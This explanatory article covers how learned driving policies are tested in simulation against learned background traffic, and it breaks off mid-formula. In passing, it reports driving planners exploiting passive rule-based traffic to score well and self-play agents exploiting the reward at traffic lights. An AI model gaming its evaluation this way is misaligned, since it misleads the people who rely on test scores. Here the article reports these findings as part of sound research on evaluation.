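# Testing learned driving policies against learned background traffic: collision rate and completion rate in simulation

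## What the test consists of

A driving policy, which many research papers call a planner, is the program that decides how an automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes. In a learned policy, a neural network makes these decisions after training on recorded human driving, simulated practice or both. Before such a policy drives on a public road, its developers run it in a simulator among other vehicles and count how often it crashes and how often it completes its trip. The other vehicles have mostly replayed recorded driving or followed simple formulas, but learned models increasingly control them too.

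Developers start in a simulator because road tests are expensive and a bad policy can hurt people on a real street (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*). Rare events also take a long time to encounter on the road. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on roads and billions of miles in simulation. Its engineers can also rerun a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to check whether the car could have safely gone ahead where it yielded.

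Simulation does not replace road testing. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman cautioned that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likewise says that nothing substitutes for driverless miles, though Waymo has an interest in that conclusion because it has driven so many. According to UN News (2026), United Nations rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible and to keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. A proposed UN technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests.

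### One episode, step by step

In *SMARTS*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) tried out a simulation platform from the Chinese company Huawei on three scenarios, one of which was the double merge. Two roads join for a stretch and then split, and some of the vehicles that enter on one side need to leave on the other. They have to weave through traffic that may be crossing the opposite way. A car that finds no gap either leaves on the wrong road or stops just before the split and waits.

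The policy under test drives a vehicle commonly called the ego. The other vehicles are social vehicles, which together make up the background traffic, and the model or rule that drives a social vehicle is a traffic agent. An episode is a single drive by the ego, from its starting position to whatever ends the drive. For example, the ego might enter a double merge on the left and have 30 seconds to reach its exit on the right.

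The simulator advances the episode in small steps, often a tenth of a second long. At the start of each step, the policy receives an observation, which describes the scene in numbers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a benchmark built on a very fast simulator. Its observation has 1,151 numbers, with 7 for the ego, 8 for each of the 31 nearest vehicles and 7 for each of 128 pieces of road. The policy turns these numbers into an action. One of the benchmark's learned policies chooses from 91 actions, which cover every combination of 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles. A simple model of vehicle motion, which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel, then calculates the ego's new position, heading and speed.

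The traffic agents move the social vehicles over the same tenth of a second. The simulator then checks whether the ego has hit another vehicle, left the road or come within 2 metres of its goal. If none of these has happened, the next step begins from the new scene. A 30-second drive takes up to 300 steps, and if the ego is still waiting for a gap in traffic after the last one, the episode ends in a timeout.

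In tests of this kind, the policy usually gets its observations directly from the simulator's record of where everything is, not from camera images. This makes the simulation fast, but it also means that nobody can test perception with it, as Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality*. The simulator in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, leaves out sensor noise, hidden objects and errors in the ego vehicle's estimate of its own position. A crash in such a simulator is therefore a failure of decision or control, and a low crash count is no evidence that the real car's cameras would have detected the other vehicle in time.

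### Open loop and closed loop

In closed-loop testing, the ego vehicle carries out the policy's choice, and the next observation starts from wherever that leaves the vehicle. Open-loop testing takes less computation and skips most of this cycle. The policy receives a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the evaluator typically measures how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. The ego vehicle never follows the proposed path, and the next moment comes from the recording, with the vehicle where the human driver had it.

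Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree about a double merge. Suppose the human driver in the recording merged behind a van, and the policy proposes merging just ahead of it. The two paths may lie close together for the first second or so, which makes the open-loop error small. In closed loop, the ego vehicle actually moves across and either merges or crashes, depending on whether the van brakes. Conversely, a policy that lets the van and two more cars pass may be driving well but have a large open-loop error, because its path is far from the recorded one. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives and the missing reactions of other vehicles among the reasons why the two kinds of test disagree.

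Small errors can also build up in closed loop, because a slight drift puts the ego in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next decision is likely to be a little worse. Open loop prevents this by returning the ego to the recording at every step. *CriticalScenes* (2026) likewise notes that a path that looks reasonable against the log may turn out not to be once the policy has to replan repeatedly in a scene that responds.

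In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between distance from the recorded path and the score in closed-loop driving. The system with the smallest average error, 0.73 metres, had the second-lowest driving score, while the best driver had an error of 0.92 metres. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but distance from the recorded path is a poor basis for choosing a system when it ranks the second-worst driver first.

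Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better because they are based on whether the proposed path causes a collision, leaves the road and makes progress, instead of only on its distance from the log. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop driving across eight systems. Some systems still changed order. A very cautious one came third in the open-loop ranking but fifth in the closed-loop one, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

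A more basic objection to replaying a whole drive in open loop is that every trip ends where the human's did, whatever the policy proposed, so a completion rate would measure nothing about the policy. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through highway work zones, found that one of its two policies got further along the route while the other committed fewer infractions. Open-loop replay could not have revealed this trade-off.

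A simulation can be closed-loop for the ego (the vehicle under test) but not for the traffic around it. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego moves freely and gets fresh observations from the simulator, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths. Researchers who use nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, call this arrangement non-reactive closed loop. Waymo calls the replay of recorded data "open-loop simulation" and objects that the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". Whatever the label, the test can show the ego forcing another vehicle to brake, or getting it to make room, only if that vehicle can respond.

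### What drives the other vehicles

Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark offers four broad kinds of background traffic. The simplest is log replay, in which each background vehicle repeats a path that someone once drove. Rule-based traffic follows a formula, most often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. IDM vehicles react only to traffic in their own lane, so in an example from Hagedorn and colleagues, they do not respond to an ego vehicle trying to change lanes beside them.

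The other two kinds are learned. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. In its plainest form, behaviour cloning, the training data are N pairs of a situation s and the action a that the human took in it, and training adjusts the policy π to make the average mismatch as small as possible. In the notation of Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

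L = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures the difference between the policy's action and the human's. The result tends to look like human driving as long as the situation resembles the recordings. Near-collisions and very aggressive merges seldom occur in recordings, and Konstantinidis and colleagues name exactly these as places where cloned behaviour does badly.

Reinforcement learning needs no human example. The policy acts in a simulator, collects a reward r at each step, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected total

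J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward can be very plain. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) an agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Nothing in that sum asks for human-like driving, so whatever resemblance there is has to come out of the practice itself.

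Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a scene. The policy learns from every vehicle's driving, and each vehicle also serves as traffic for the others. The method suits fast simulators. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy for 100 billion vehicle steps in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. At 0.1 seconds per step, that is about 300 years of driving.

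The policies under test come from the same training methods as the background traffic. An ego vehicle trained by imitation may be tested in traffic trained by self-play, or the reverse. In some tests, the ego vehicle and all the vehicles around it run copies of the same network.

### Two rates and at least three outcomes

After many episodes, the tester reports a collision rate and a completion rate. In their simplest form, the collision rate is the fraction of episodes in which the ego collides, and the completion rate is the fraction in which it reaches its goal in time. Zhou and colleagues defined the rates almost identically, but they counted collisions instead of episodes with a collision. The two counts are equal when the first collision ends the episode.

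Suppose the ego attempts the double merge 200 times. It reaches the exit in 164 episodes, hits something in 12 and runs out of time in 24. The completion rate is 82% and the collision rate is 6%. The other 12% of episodes count as neither completions nor collisions, as when the car waits for a gap until time runs out. Subtracting the collision rate from 100% therefore does not give the completion rate.

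Many drives can end with neither a crash nor a completed trip. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, one learning method had a collision rate of 10% and a completion rate of 7% at an intersection where there was no background traffic and all the other vehicles were also in training, so about 83% of drives ended in neither outcome. On a two-way road, another method never crashed but completed only 96% of its drives, and replays confirmed that the remaining vehicles had not arrived before the episode ended. These figures are averages over ten episodes, which are far too few to rank the methods but enough to show that the two rates need not add up to 100%.

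Simulators differ in how an episode can end and how long it can last. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* treats leaving the assigned route as a fourth outcome, separate from success, collision and timeout. *SceneFactory* (2026) stops an episode after 50 seconds if nothing else has ended it, while nuPlan's drives last 15 seconds. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), a collision does not end the episode, so a car can hit another and still reach its goal.

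### Three meanings of "mixed traffic"

Researchers who run this kind of test often promise results for mixed traffic, or "mixed autonomy", a term with three different meanings. On real roads, it means that people drive some of the vehicles and automated systems drive the rest. The tests are worth running because of this situation, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as automated vehicles gradually joining road networks that human drivers dominate.

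In a simulator, some agents may model human drivers and others automated vehicles, but no person takes part. How closely the simulated human drivers resemble real ones depends on the data and training used to build them, and a tester has to check this separately.

Often, the test places a single automated ego vehicle among rule-based vehicles that stand in for human drivers. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators typically use simple rules or replayed recordings for background traffic. Such rules reproduce important features of traffic as a whole, but they are poor at representing how much individual drivers vary and adapt. A policy that merges safely among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula, has yet to be tested against a driver who sees its indicator and speeds up to close the gap.

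## Choosing the vehicles that fill the scene

A social vehicle can respond only to what its traffic agent takes into account, so the choice of agent limits which of the ego's mistakes a test can expose. The choice also affects how much computation the test needs. In 10,000 drives of 30 seconds, with 30 social vehicles per drive and a decision for each vehicle every tenth of a second, the traffic agents make 90 million decisions.

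Log replay involves no decisions and takes almost no compute. Tests that otherwise use reactive traffic often still use it for some road users. In BehaviorBench (Distelzweig et al.), for example, pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths whichever model drives the cars, so a pedestrian in the ego vehicle's way will not hurry or step back.

### A formula for following the car ahead

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a vehicle's acceleration as follows:

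dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed it would settle at on an empty road, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how quickly the acceleration fades as v approaches v₀. The term s\* is the gap that the model treats as safe. In its standard form it is

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap in standing traffic, T the time the vehicle keeps between itself and the one ahead, Δv the speed at which it is closing in, and b a braking rate. Distelzweig and colleagues set v₀ to 15 m/s, s₀ to 1 metre, T to 1.5 seconds, a to 1 m/s², b to 3 m/s² and δ to 4.

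Suppose an IDM vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 8 m/s. The safe gap is 1 + 15 + 5.8 = 21.8 metres, slightly more than the actual gap. The speed term is 0.198 and the gap term is 1.185, so the acceleration is 1 − 0.198 − 1.185 = −0.38 m/s². After a tenth of a second the vehicle has slowed to 9.96 m/s, and the calculation repeats with the new gap.

The equation includes only one other vehicle, the one ahead. Suppose the van is now 60 metres ahead of the IDM vehicle and driving at 10 m/s, while the ego drives at the same speed in the next lane, 5 metres in front of the IDM vehicle. The ego indicates and starts to drift across. The formula doesn't include the ego yet, so the gap s is still 60 metres and the IDM vehicle accelerates gently at 0.73 m/s². Once the simulator counts the ego as the vehicle ahead, s drops to 5 metres and the formula gives a deceleration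 of 9.4 m/s², which is an emergency stop and three times the maximum deceleration in the benchmark's settings.

Vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) never make room for the ego vehicle or deliberately block it, but they brake as hard as the simulator allows once it has forced its way in. Hagedorn and colleagues warn that planners can exploit this passivity to score well. A policy that cuts in without looking for a gap may get through IDM traffic without a collision because every vehicle behind it has perfect brakes and no reaction time.

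Developers can add further rules, such as MOBIL, a companion formula that determines when a vehicle should change lanes. The benchmark interPlan includes conservative and assertive versions of IDM with different parameters. These change how closely a vehicle follows the one ahead, but the equation still leaves out the next lane. Each further manoeuvre, such as giving way at a junction or letting another vehicle merge, needs its own rule.

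"IDM traffic" also differs between simulators, because the formula sets only speed and each simulator has its own way of steering the vehicles. In nuPlan they follow the centre of the lane, while in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, they follow the paths that human drivers took. This can greatly affect the collision count. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, ran their policy through 44,097 Waymax scenarios and examined all 187 collisions. They attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by IDM vehicles, such as swerving into the ego, 41.7% to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping, and the remaining five collisions to their own policy. Developers have a reason to be lenient when judging their own policy, but even a stricter reviewer would have to exclude the scenarios that began with a collision.

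The IDM formula takes only a few arithmetic operations per vehicle, but the rest of the simulator can take much longer to run. Distelzweig and colleagues timed the same 100 scenarios in two simulators, with IDM driving both the ego vehicle and the traffic. A 15-second drive took 27 seconds in nuPlan and under 2 seconds in their own simulator.

### Imitating drivers one half-second at a time

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to traffic. It cuts recorded drives into half-second pieces, groups similar pieces and keeps a representative of each group. These representatives, called tokens, form a vocabulary of movements. One token might be driving straight at a steady speed, and another braking while turning slightly left. Roads have their own vocabulary, made of pieces up to 5 metres long.

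A recorded drive then becomes a sequence of tokens, and the network learns to predict each one from what came before. For every vehicle it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training minimises

L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens, nearby vehicles, nearby road)

The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the human's actual movement a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that movement a probability of 0.01. Because the network outputs a set of probabilities rather than a single best path, it can represent a driver who is equally likely to brake or speed up, whereas predicting the average of the two would produce a driver who does neither.

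The network bases its prediction on the vehicle's own past, the pieces of road around it and the other vehicles within 50 metres in any direction, so a car drifting across from the next lane is included from the start. Whether the simulated driver responds sensibly to that car depends on the training data, which contain many examples of human drivers responding to merging vehicles.

Copied movements rarely fit exactly, and the errors add up with each token. To prepare the network for this, Wu and colleagues sometimes replaced the closest token with a near neighbour during training and continued from the slightly wrong position. This trained the network to predict sensible movements for vehicles that had already strayed a little.

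Hagedorn and colleagues built SMART into nuPlan. Every half-second, the program re-encodes the whole scene, including the last second of movement and wherever the ego has gone since the previous prediction. The network then predicts one token per vehicle, and the program converts each token into five movements of a tenth of a second, which nuPlan carries out. The original SMART instead saves time by reusing its encoding of earlier steps, and Wu and colleagues report that it needs less than 15 milliseconds per prediction.

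The half-second prediction cycle delays the background vehicles' reactions. If the ego swerves just after a prediction, a vehicle behind it at 15 m/s travels about 7 metres before it can respond. Human drivers also need time to react, so the delay is not unrealistic in itself, but its length depends on when in the cycle the ego moves.

A less obvious choice is which token to use. Hagedorn and colleagues always took the most probable one, which makes every run repeatable. But suppose 70% of drivers in some situation let a merging car in and 30% close the gap. Under this rule, every simulated driver in that situation lets the ego in, so the test never includes drivers who close the gap. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities includes these drivers, but makes results vary from run to run. The software supports both methods.

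A research group can train the model on modest hardware. The nuPlan version has 7 million adjustable parameters, and Hagedorn and colleagues trained it on 150,000 recorded scenes in four days, using one graphics processor. Distelzweig and colleagues used a smaller version with 1 million parameters.

The main weakness of imitated traffic is that it crashes more often than the people it imitates. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports that in the two best entries in Waymo's 2024 competition for simulated traffic, vehicles collided in 5 to 6% of scenarios and left the road in 6 to 12%, while the human drivers in the recordings hardly ever did either. When a background vehicle hits the ego vehicle for no reason, or crashes and blocks the ego vehicle's exit, someone has to work out whether the failed drive is evidence about the policy under test.

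### Diffusion agents that can change course

A second family of imitation models works by removing noise. During training, a diffusion model receives recorded paths mixed with random noise and learns to estimate what the noise was. To generate traffic, it starts from noise and subtracts its estimate in several steps until plausible paths remain. With x⁰ for the recorded paths, ε for the noise, k for its strength, g for the mixing and c for the map, training minimises the average of

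‖ε − ε_θ(g(x⁰, k), c, k)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate.

If the whole scene has the same noise level, the model generates the next several seconds all at once, and the vehicles then follow a plan that may no longer suit what the ego is doing. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by following an earlier model, Nexus, which gives each vehicle its own noise level at each moment. The noise is low for the known past and high for the future. As the simulation advances, finished moments drop out and new, noisy ones are added at the far end. When the ego moves, the program writes its actual position into the scene with a low noise level, and the model uses that position to generate the rest of the other vehicles' futures. This happens ten times a second, compared with twice a second for SMART.

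Peng and colleagues did not use the model for every vehicle. At each step their program scores how strongly vehicle i interacts with the ego:

I_i = w_d · exp(−d_i/d₀) + w_v · |v_i|/max|v| + w_h · (1 − |cos Δθ_i|)

The first term depends on the distance d_i, the second on the vehicle's speed relative to the ego, and the third on the difference in heading, Δθ_i. The w's are weights and d₀ is a distance threshold. The k highest-scoring vehicles react, where k is fixed, and the others replay their recordings. This saves computation and keeps most of the scene close to real traffic, since a replayed vehicle cannot drift from its recording.

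The scoring rule may be a poor fit for merges. As an illustration, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 20 metres, a car 4 metres to the side of the ego with the same speed and heading scores 0.82, all of it for distance. A car crossing at a right angle 40 metres away, with the highest relative speed in the scene, scores 0.14 + 1 + 1 = 2.14. If only a few vehicles can react, the rule may choose cars on the crossing road and leave the adjacent car on replay, although that is the car a lane change affects. Larger weights on distance or a larger k would prevent this.

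Partial replay also cuts chain reactions short. If the ego merges and the reactive car behind it brakes, a replayed car behind that one will still follow its recorded motion and may hit the slowed car. A tester who wants to know whether the ego causes trouble further back needs the whole queue to react.

### Traffic from self-play

Self-play can avoid the clumsiness of imitated drivers because the reward can penalise crashes directly. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained a very small network, with about 50,000 parameters, on 10,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. Each vehicle started where a human driver had started and had about nine seconds to reach that driver's final position. It received the positions and speeds of other vehicles within 50 metres but had no memory of earlier moments.

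The researchers trained the network for 24 hours on one graphics processor, then tested it on 10,000 scenes that were not in its training data. On average, 99.8% of the vehicles in a scene reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The collision and off-road rates add up to under 0.8%, far below the imitation models' rates, although those rates count scenarios rather than vehicles. With 20 vehicles in a scene and two in each collision, a 0.44% collision rate still means a crash in about one scene in 23.

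The figures come from simulations in which every vehicle runs a copy of the same policy. They show that the agents rarely ruin a scene by crashing into each other, but they don't measure how the agents would respond to other drivers.

Faster simulators have since cut the time needed to train background traffic from a day or more to minutes. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulator that trains on about 300,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor and reproduces the 24-hour result in about 15 minutes. Nocturne, an earlier simulator from the same line of work, ran at 2,000 steps per second and needed two days to train agents that reached 80% of their goals, which PufferDrive does in about four minutes. Neither PufferDrive 2.0 nor BehaviorBench, which builds on PufferDrive, has traffic lights, so neither can supply a driver who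 runs a red light.

The larger problem with self-play is that many ways of driving can earn a reward for arriving safely. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that an agent may learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road if nothing in the reward rules this out. Even without such extremes, copies can settle on conventions of their own. If they all learn that the car on the right goes first through a narrow gap, they will avoid crashing there without driving much like the drivers the ego has to cope with.

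One remedy is to tie self-play to a little human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues first trained a policy τ to copy 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second policy π by self-play with an added penalty for departing from the first:

L = L_RL + λ · E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)]

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective, written as a loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from the probabilities in τ. Suppose human drivers in front of a narrow gap wait 80% of the time and go 20% of the time. A policy that waits 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.36, while one that waits 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.09. The penalty is therefore large for driving that people would find bizarre and small for slight differences in boldness. Training took 15 hours on one graphics processor, and the resulting policy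 caused fewer collisions when driving among replayed human drivers than a policy trained with plain self-play.

*SPACeR* (2025) presents a similar method that uses a large token-based model of human driving, like SMART, as the human reference. Running such a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, this is why the SPACeR policies trained on 1 billion steps, while their own trained on 20 billion.

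*TerraZero* (2026) objects that the imitation terms in such methods hold the policy close to the recordings and keep self-play from exploring beyond them. Testers who want ordinary traffic use these methods precisely to stay close to the recordings. The objection matters more to testers looking for human behaviour too rare to appear in half an hour of data.

The same technique can produce traffic for a city where nobody has recorded any. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that imitated Boston drivers and trained it by self-play on a map of Singapore, where people drive on the left. Besides the map, they used only general facts such as speed limits and traffic density. The share of vehicles reaching their goals rose from 42% to over 90%, and the driving became more like local driving. Agents trained this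 way may still merge as Boston drivers do, because local habits such as how readily drivers let others in can't be learned from a map.

### One network, several driving styles

Self-play with a single reward gives every vehicle the same priorities, whereas reward conditioning varies them. At the start of each training episode, every vehicle gets random weights for the parts of its reward, such as the penalty for a collision or for harsh braking. The network receives these weights as an extra input, so it learns to drive under any combination of weights in the training range. The tester can then choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

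The best-known example is GigaFlow, a simulator and training system developed by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. A single network with six million parameters drives cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 of them in each simulated world. Each agent receives its own reward weights but not those of the others. A car approaching a red light may have a large penalty for running it or almost none, and the other agents can observe only its behaviour. In training, some agents drove cautiously, some were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. A policy trained among them therefore cannot rely on all other agents following the same conventions.

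The simulated vehicles covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole run cost under $8,000. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tracked how the policy learned to merge where an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, those in the far lane sometimes got across, and after 100 billion they all did so reliably.

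GigaFlow is not public, so other groups have to rebuild it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes how researchers who hope to deploy a policy in Tartu, Estonia, tried GigaFlow's main ideas in PufferDrive. Their policies performed worse than GigaFlow on standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Reward conditioning did produce the intended range of driving styles, which is encouraging for anyone who needs varied traffic more than an excellent driver.

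GigaFlow's variety also has limits. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as its cars. The simplified two-wheel model of a car suits cyclists reasonably well, but not pedestrians, who can stop abruptly or step sideways. SHRED therefore gives each kind of road user its own equations of motion, rewards and goals.

Distelzweig and colleagues used reward conditioning to make three traffic agents from one network. The agents differ only in the ten conditioning values given to the network. The five values below show the contrast most clearly.

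| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which a penalty applies (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Weight on collisions | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on leaving the road | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on harsh movements | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Time to collision below which a penalty applies (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 12 m/s is 20 metres behind another and closing at 4 m/s, so that it would hit the other vehicle in five seconds at that rate. Under the cautious settings, it is both too fast and too close, and loses 0.1 points for each at every step. This adds up to 2 points per second, twice what it earns for reaching its goal. Under the normal or aggressive settings, it loses nothing for speed or distance, so only the cautious vehicle has a reason to slow down this early.

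The aggressive agent is less reckless than its collision weight suggests. The full penalty for a collision is the weight plus a tenth of the speed in m/s. At 12 m/s, the penalty is 1.5 points for the aggressive agent and 4.2 for the cautious one. The cautious agent's penalty is therefore less than three times the aggressive agent's, although its weight is ten times as large. The aggressive agent also loses more by crashing than it gains by arriving.

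Distelzweig and colleagues checked whether each setting affects the behaviour it is meant to control. With the network driving the ego among IDM vehicles, they changed one setting at a time from its normal value. Halving the speed limit lowered the average speed from about 9 m/s to 6.7 m/s. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised the at-fault collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the weight on harsh movements raised their number per drive from 0.6 to 5.1. Cutting the lane-alignment weight to about a fiftieth had no clear effect. A tester who creates a new driver by changing a setting should therefore check that the change has the intended effect before naming the driver.

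The styles can also produce odd behavior that affects the ego's completion rate. One cautious vehicle stopped at the entrance to an intersection and stayed there for the whole episode, although the human driver in the recording had gone straight in. Another reversed to make room for an aggressive vehicle. An ego stuck behind such a car will time out without having made any obvious mistake.

### Learned agents only where they matter

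Running a neural network for every car in a simulated city often wastes computation, since most cars are following a lane far from anything interesting. Zhou and colleagues designed their 2020 platform, SMARTS, around this problem. It has a library of driving models, called the Social Agent Zoo, and a mechanism called bubbles for assigning those models to vehicles.

The zoo can hold any driving agent, from a short script to the full software of an automated car. The agents can receive different information and run on different kinds of computer. Zhou and colleagues expected the zoo to grow in rounds, with existing agents filling the scenes in which new agents train, and the new agents then joining the zoo. Because agents that train only with each other could drift away from human driving, they wanted at least some of the agents to come from recorded driving or expert knowledge.

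A bubble is a region of the map where agents from the zoo take over the social vehicles. It can also have a time limit or other conditions. Outside it, an established traffic simulator called SUMO moves the vehicles by simple rules. In a double merge, a tester might draw the bubble around the stretch where the two roads run together. As a SUMO vehicle enters, SMARTS gives it a detailed physical model and simulated sensors, starts the agent's program, connects it to the vehicle and switches control to the agent. Because every agent runs as a separate process, one computer can handle the traffic of a whole city while many others run the agents inside the bubbles.

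Bubbles and the scoring rule in nuPlan-R both save computation by giving only some vehicles a learned policy. A bubble selects vehicles by location, so all the vehicles in the merge can react to one another and a chain reaction can spread through the queue. The scoring rule updates its selection as the ego vehicle moves, which suits a long drive where nobody knows in advance where an interaction will occur.

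A vehicle enters the bubble with the speed and spacing that SUMO's rules gave it. If the bubble begins just before the merge, the learned agents start in a queue with regular gaps, which helps the ego vehicle. Starting the bubble a few hundred metres earlier would give the agents time to form their own queue, but would require somewhat more computation.

### Deciding who shares the road with the ego

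A tester can fill the scene with human-like agents, copies of the ego's policy, other automated policies, or a mix of these. This choice affects what the collision and completion rates measure.

Human-like traffic tests how a policy would cope with today's drivers, which is what matters for a first deployment. SMART, the diffusion agents of nuPlan-R, and self-play with a human anchor are all candidates. Replayed human drivers have a narrower use. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues use them to test whether a policy has learned human conventions, since a replayed driver will not adapt to a policy that has not. They also warn that some collisions are unavoidable, because a replayed car can drive into the ego vehicle from behind.

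Filling the scene with copies of the ego's policy tests whether identical vehicles, such as a fleet of robotaxis, can share a street. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues treat this as a test of internal consistency and a check that training has worked. Crashes between copies reveal a problem with the policy, but a policy may avoid them only because it has learned what its copies will do. Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play policies crash far more often when the traffic is unfamiliar.

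A policy may be tested against the same kinds of traffic it trained with, and this is not always obvious. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a policy called DriveRL on equal numbers of scenes with log replay and with IDM vehicles, then evaluated it on nuPlan, whose two standard kinds of traffic are also log replay and IDM. The policy had therefore trained with both kinds of traffic, even if the test roads were new to it. Anyone judging a collision rate should check for this overlap, because a result obtained in familiar traffic is weak evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar traffic.

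Other automated policies stand in for the cars of a competing company. Two policies may each drive well among people and still clash, for example if each waits for the other at a junction or expects the other to brake. Competitors rarely share their software, so a tester has to use substitutes. The planners that Hagedorn and colleagues evaluated are an obvious source because their code is public and trained versions are available. They include rule-based, imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained planners. Each would need some adaptation to drive a social vehicle, and running a full planner for every car takes more computation than any other kind of traffic considered here.

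Blending different types of vehicles comes closest to mixed traffic on real roads, and it can be done across scenes or within one. In DriveRL, each training scene contained either replayed or IDM vehicles. BehaviorBench can also mix agents within a scene, either by setting the fractions of replayed and IDM vehicles or by assigning the aggressive, normal and cautious styles in turn. Only mixing within a scene tests the ego against different behaviors together rather than separately, such as when it is between a car that brakes early and another that is pushing from behind.

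The proportions of human-like and automated vehicles determine how often the ego meets several automated vehicles at once. Suppose 10% of vehicles are automated and the ego interacts with five others in each episode, drawn at random. All five are human-like in 59% of episodes (0.9⁵), exactly one is automated in 33%, and two or more are automated in only 8%. Out of 200 episodes, about 16 would show how the ego behaves among several automated vehicles, and the overall rates would hardly change even if it behaved terribly in those 16.

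Fixing the composition in advance is more informative. The tester can run the same number of episodes with no automated neighbours, with one, with two and so on, and report the rates for each group. Weighting each group by its expected frequency then gives an estimate for a particular road. If 10% of vehicles are automated, the weights here are 59% for no automated neighbours, 33% for one and 8% for two or more. If the share rises to 30%, the tester can recalculate the weights without rerunning the simulations.

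## Checking the traffic before using it

Suppose the ego is waiting for a gap at the end of a double merge when a social vehicle hits it from behind. The simulator counts this toward the policy's collision rate, although the policy did nothing wrong. A tester can find out how often this happens by examining how the traffic drives before scoring any policy against it.

Some checks set a limit, for example that vehicles must stay on the road. Others compare the traffic with recorded driving. If human drivers often follow closely, simulated drivers should too. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues prefer the comparison, because a vehicle can stay within every limit without driving like a person. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) give the extreme case of traffic that never moves, which can have a collision rate of zero.

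### The Sim Agents Challenge score

The best-known comparison with recordings is the Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that Waymo opened in 2023. An entrant's model receives about one second of a recorded scene, with up to 128 road users, and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. Each scene has only one recorded future, so the score measures how likely the model is to produce that future, as estimated from the 32 simulations.

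Take the speed of one car. The 32 runs have 80 steps each and give 2,560 simulated speeds, which the scoring program sorts into a histogram. If p(xₜ) is the share of simulated speeds in the same bin as the recorded speed at step t, and T is the number of steps, the car's likelihood for speed is

m = exp[(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ)]

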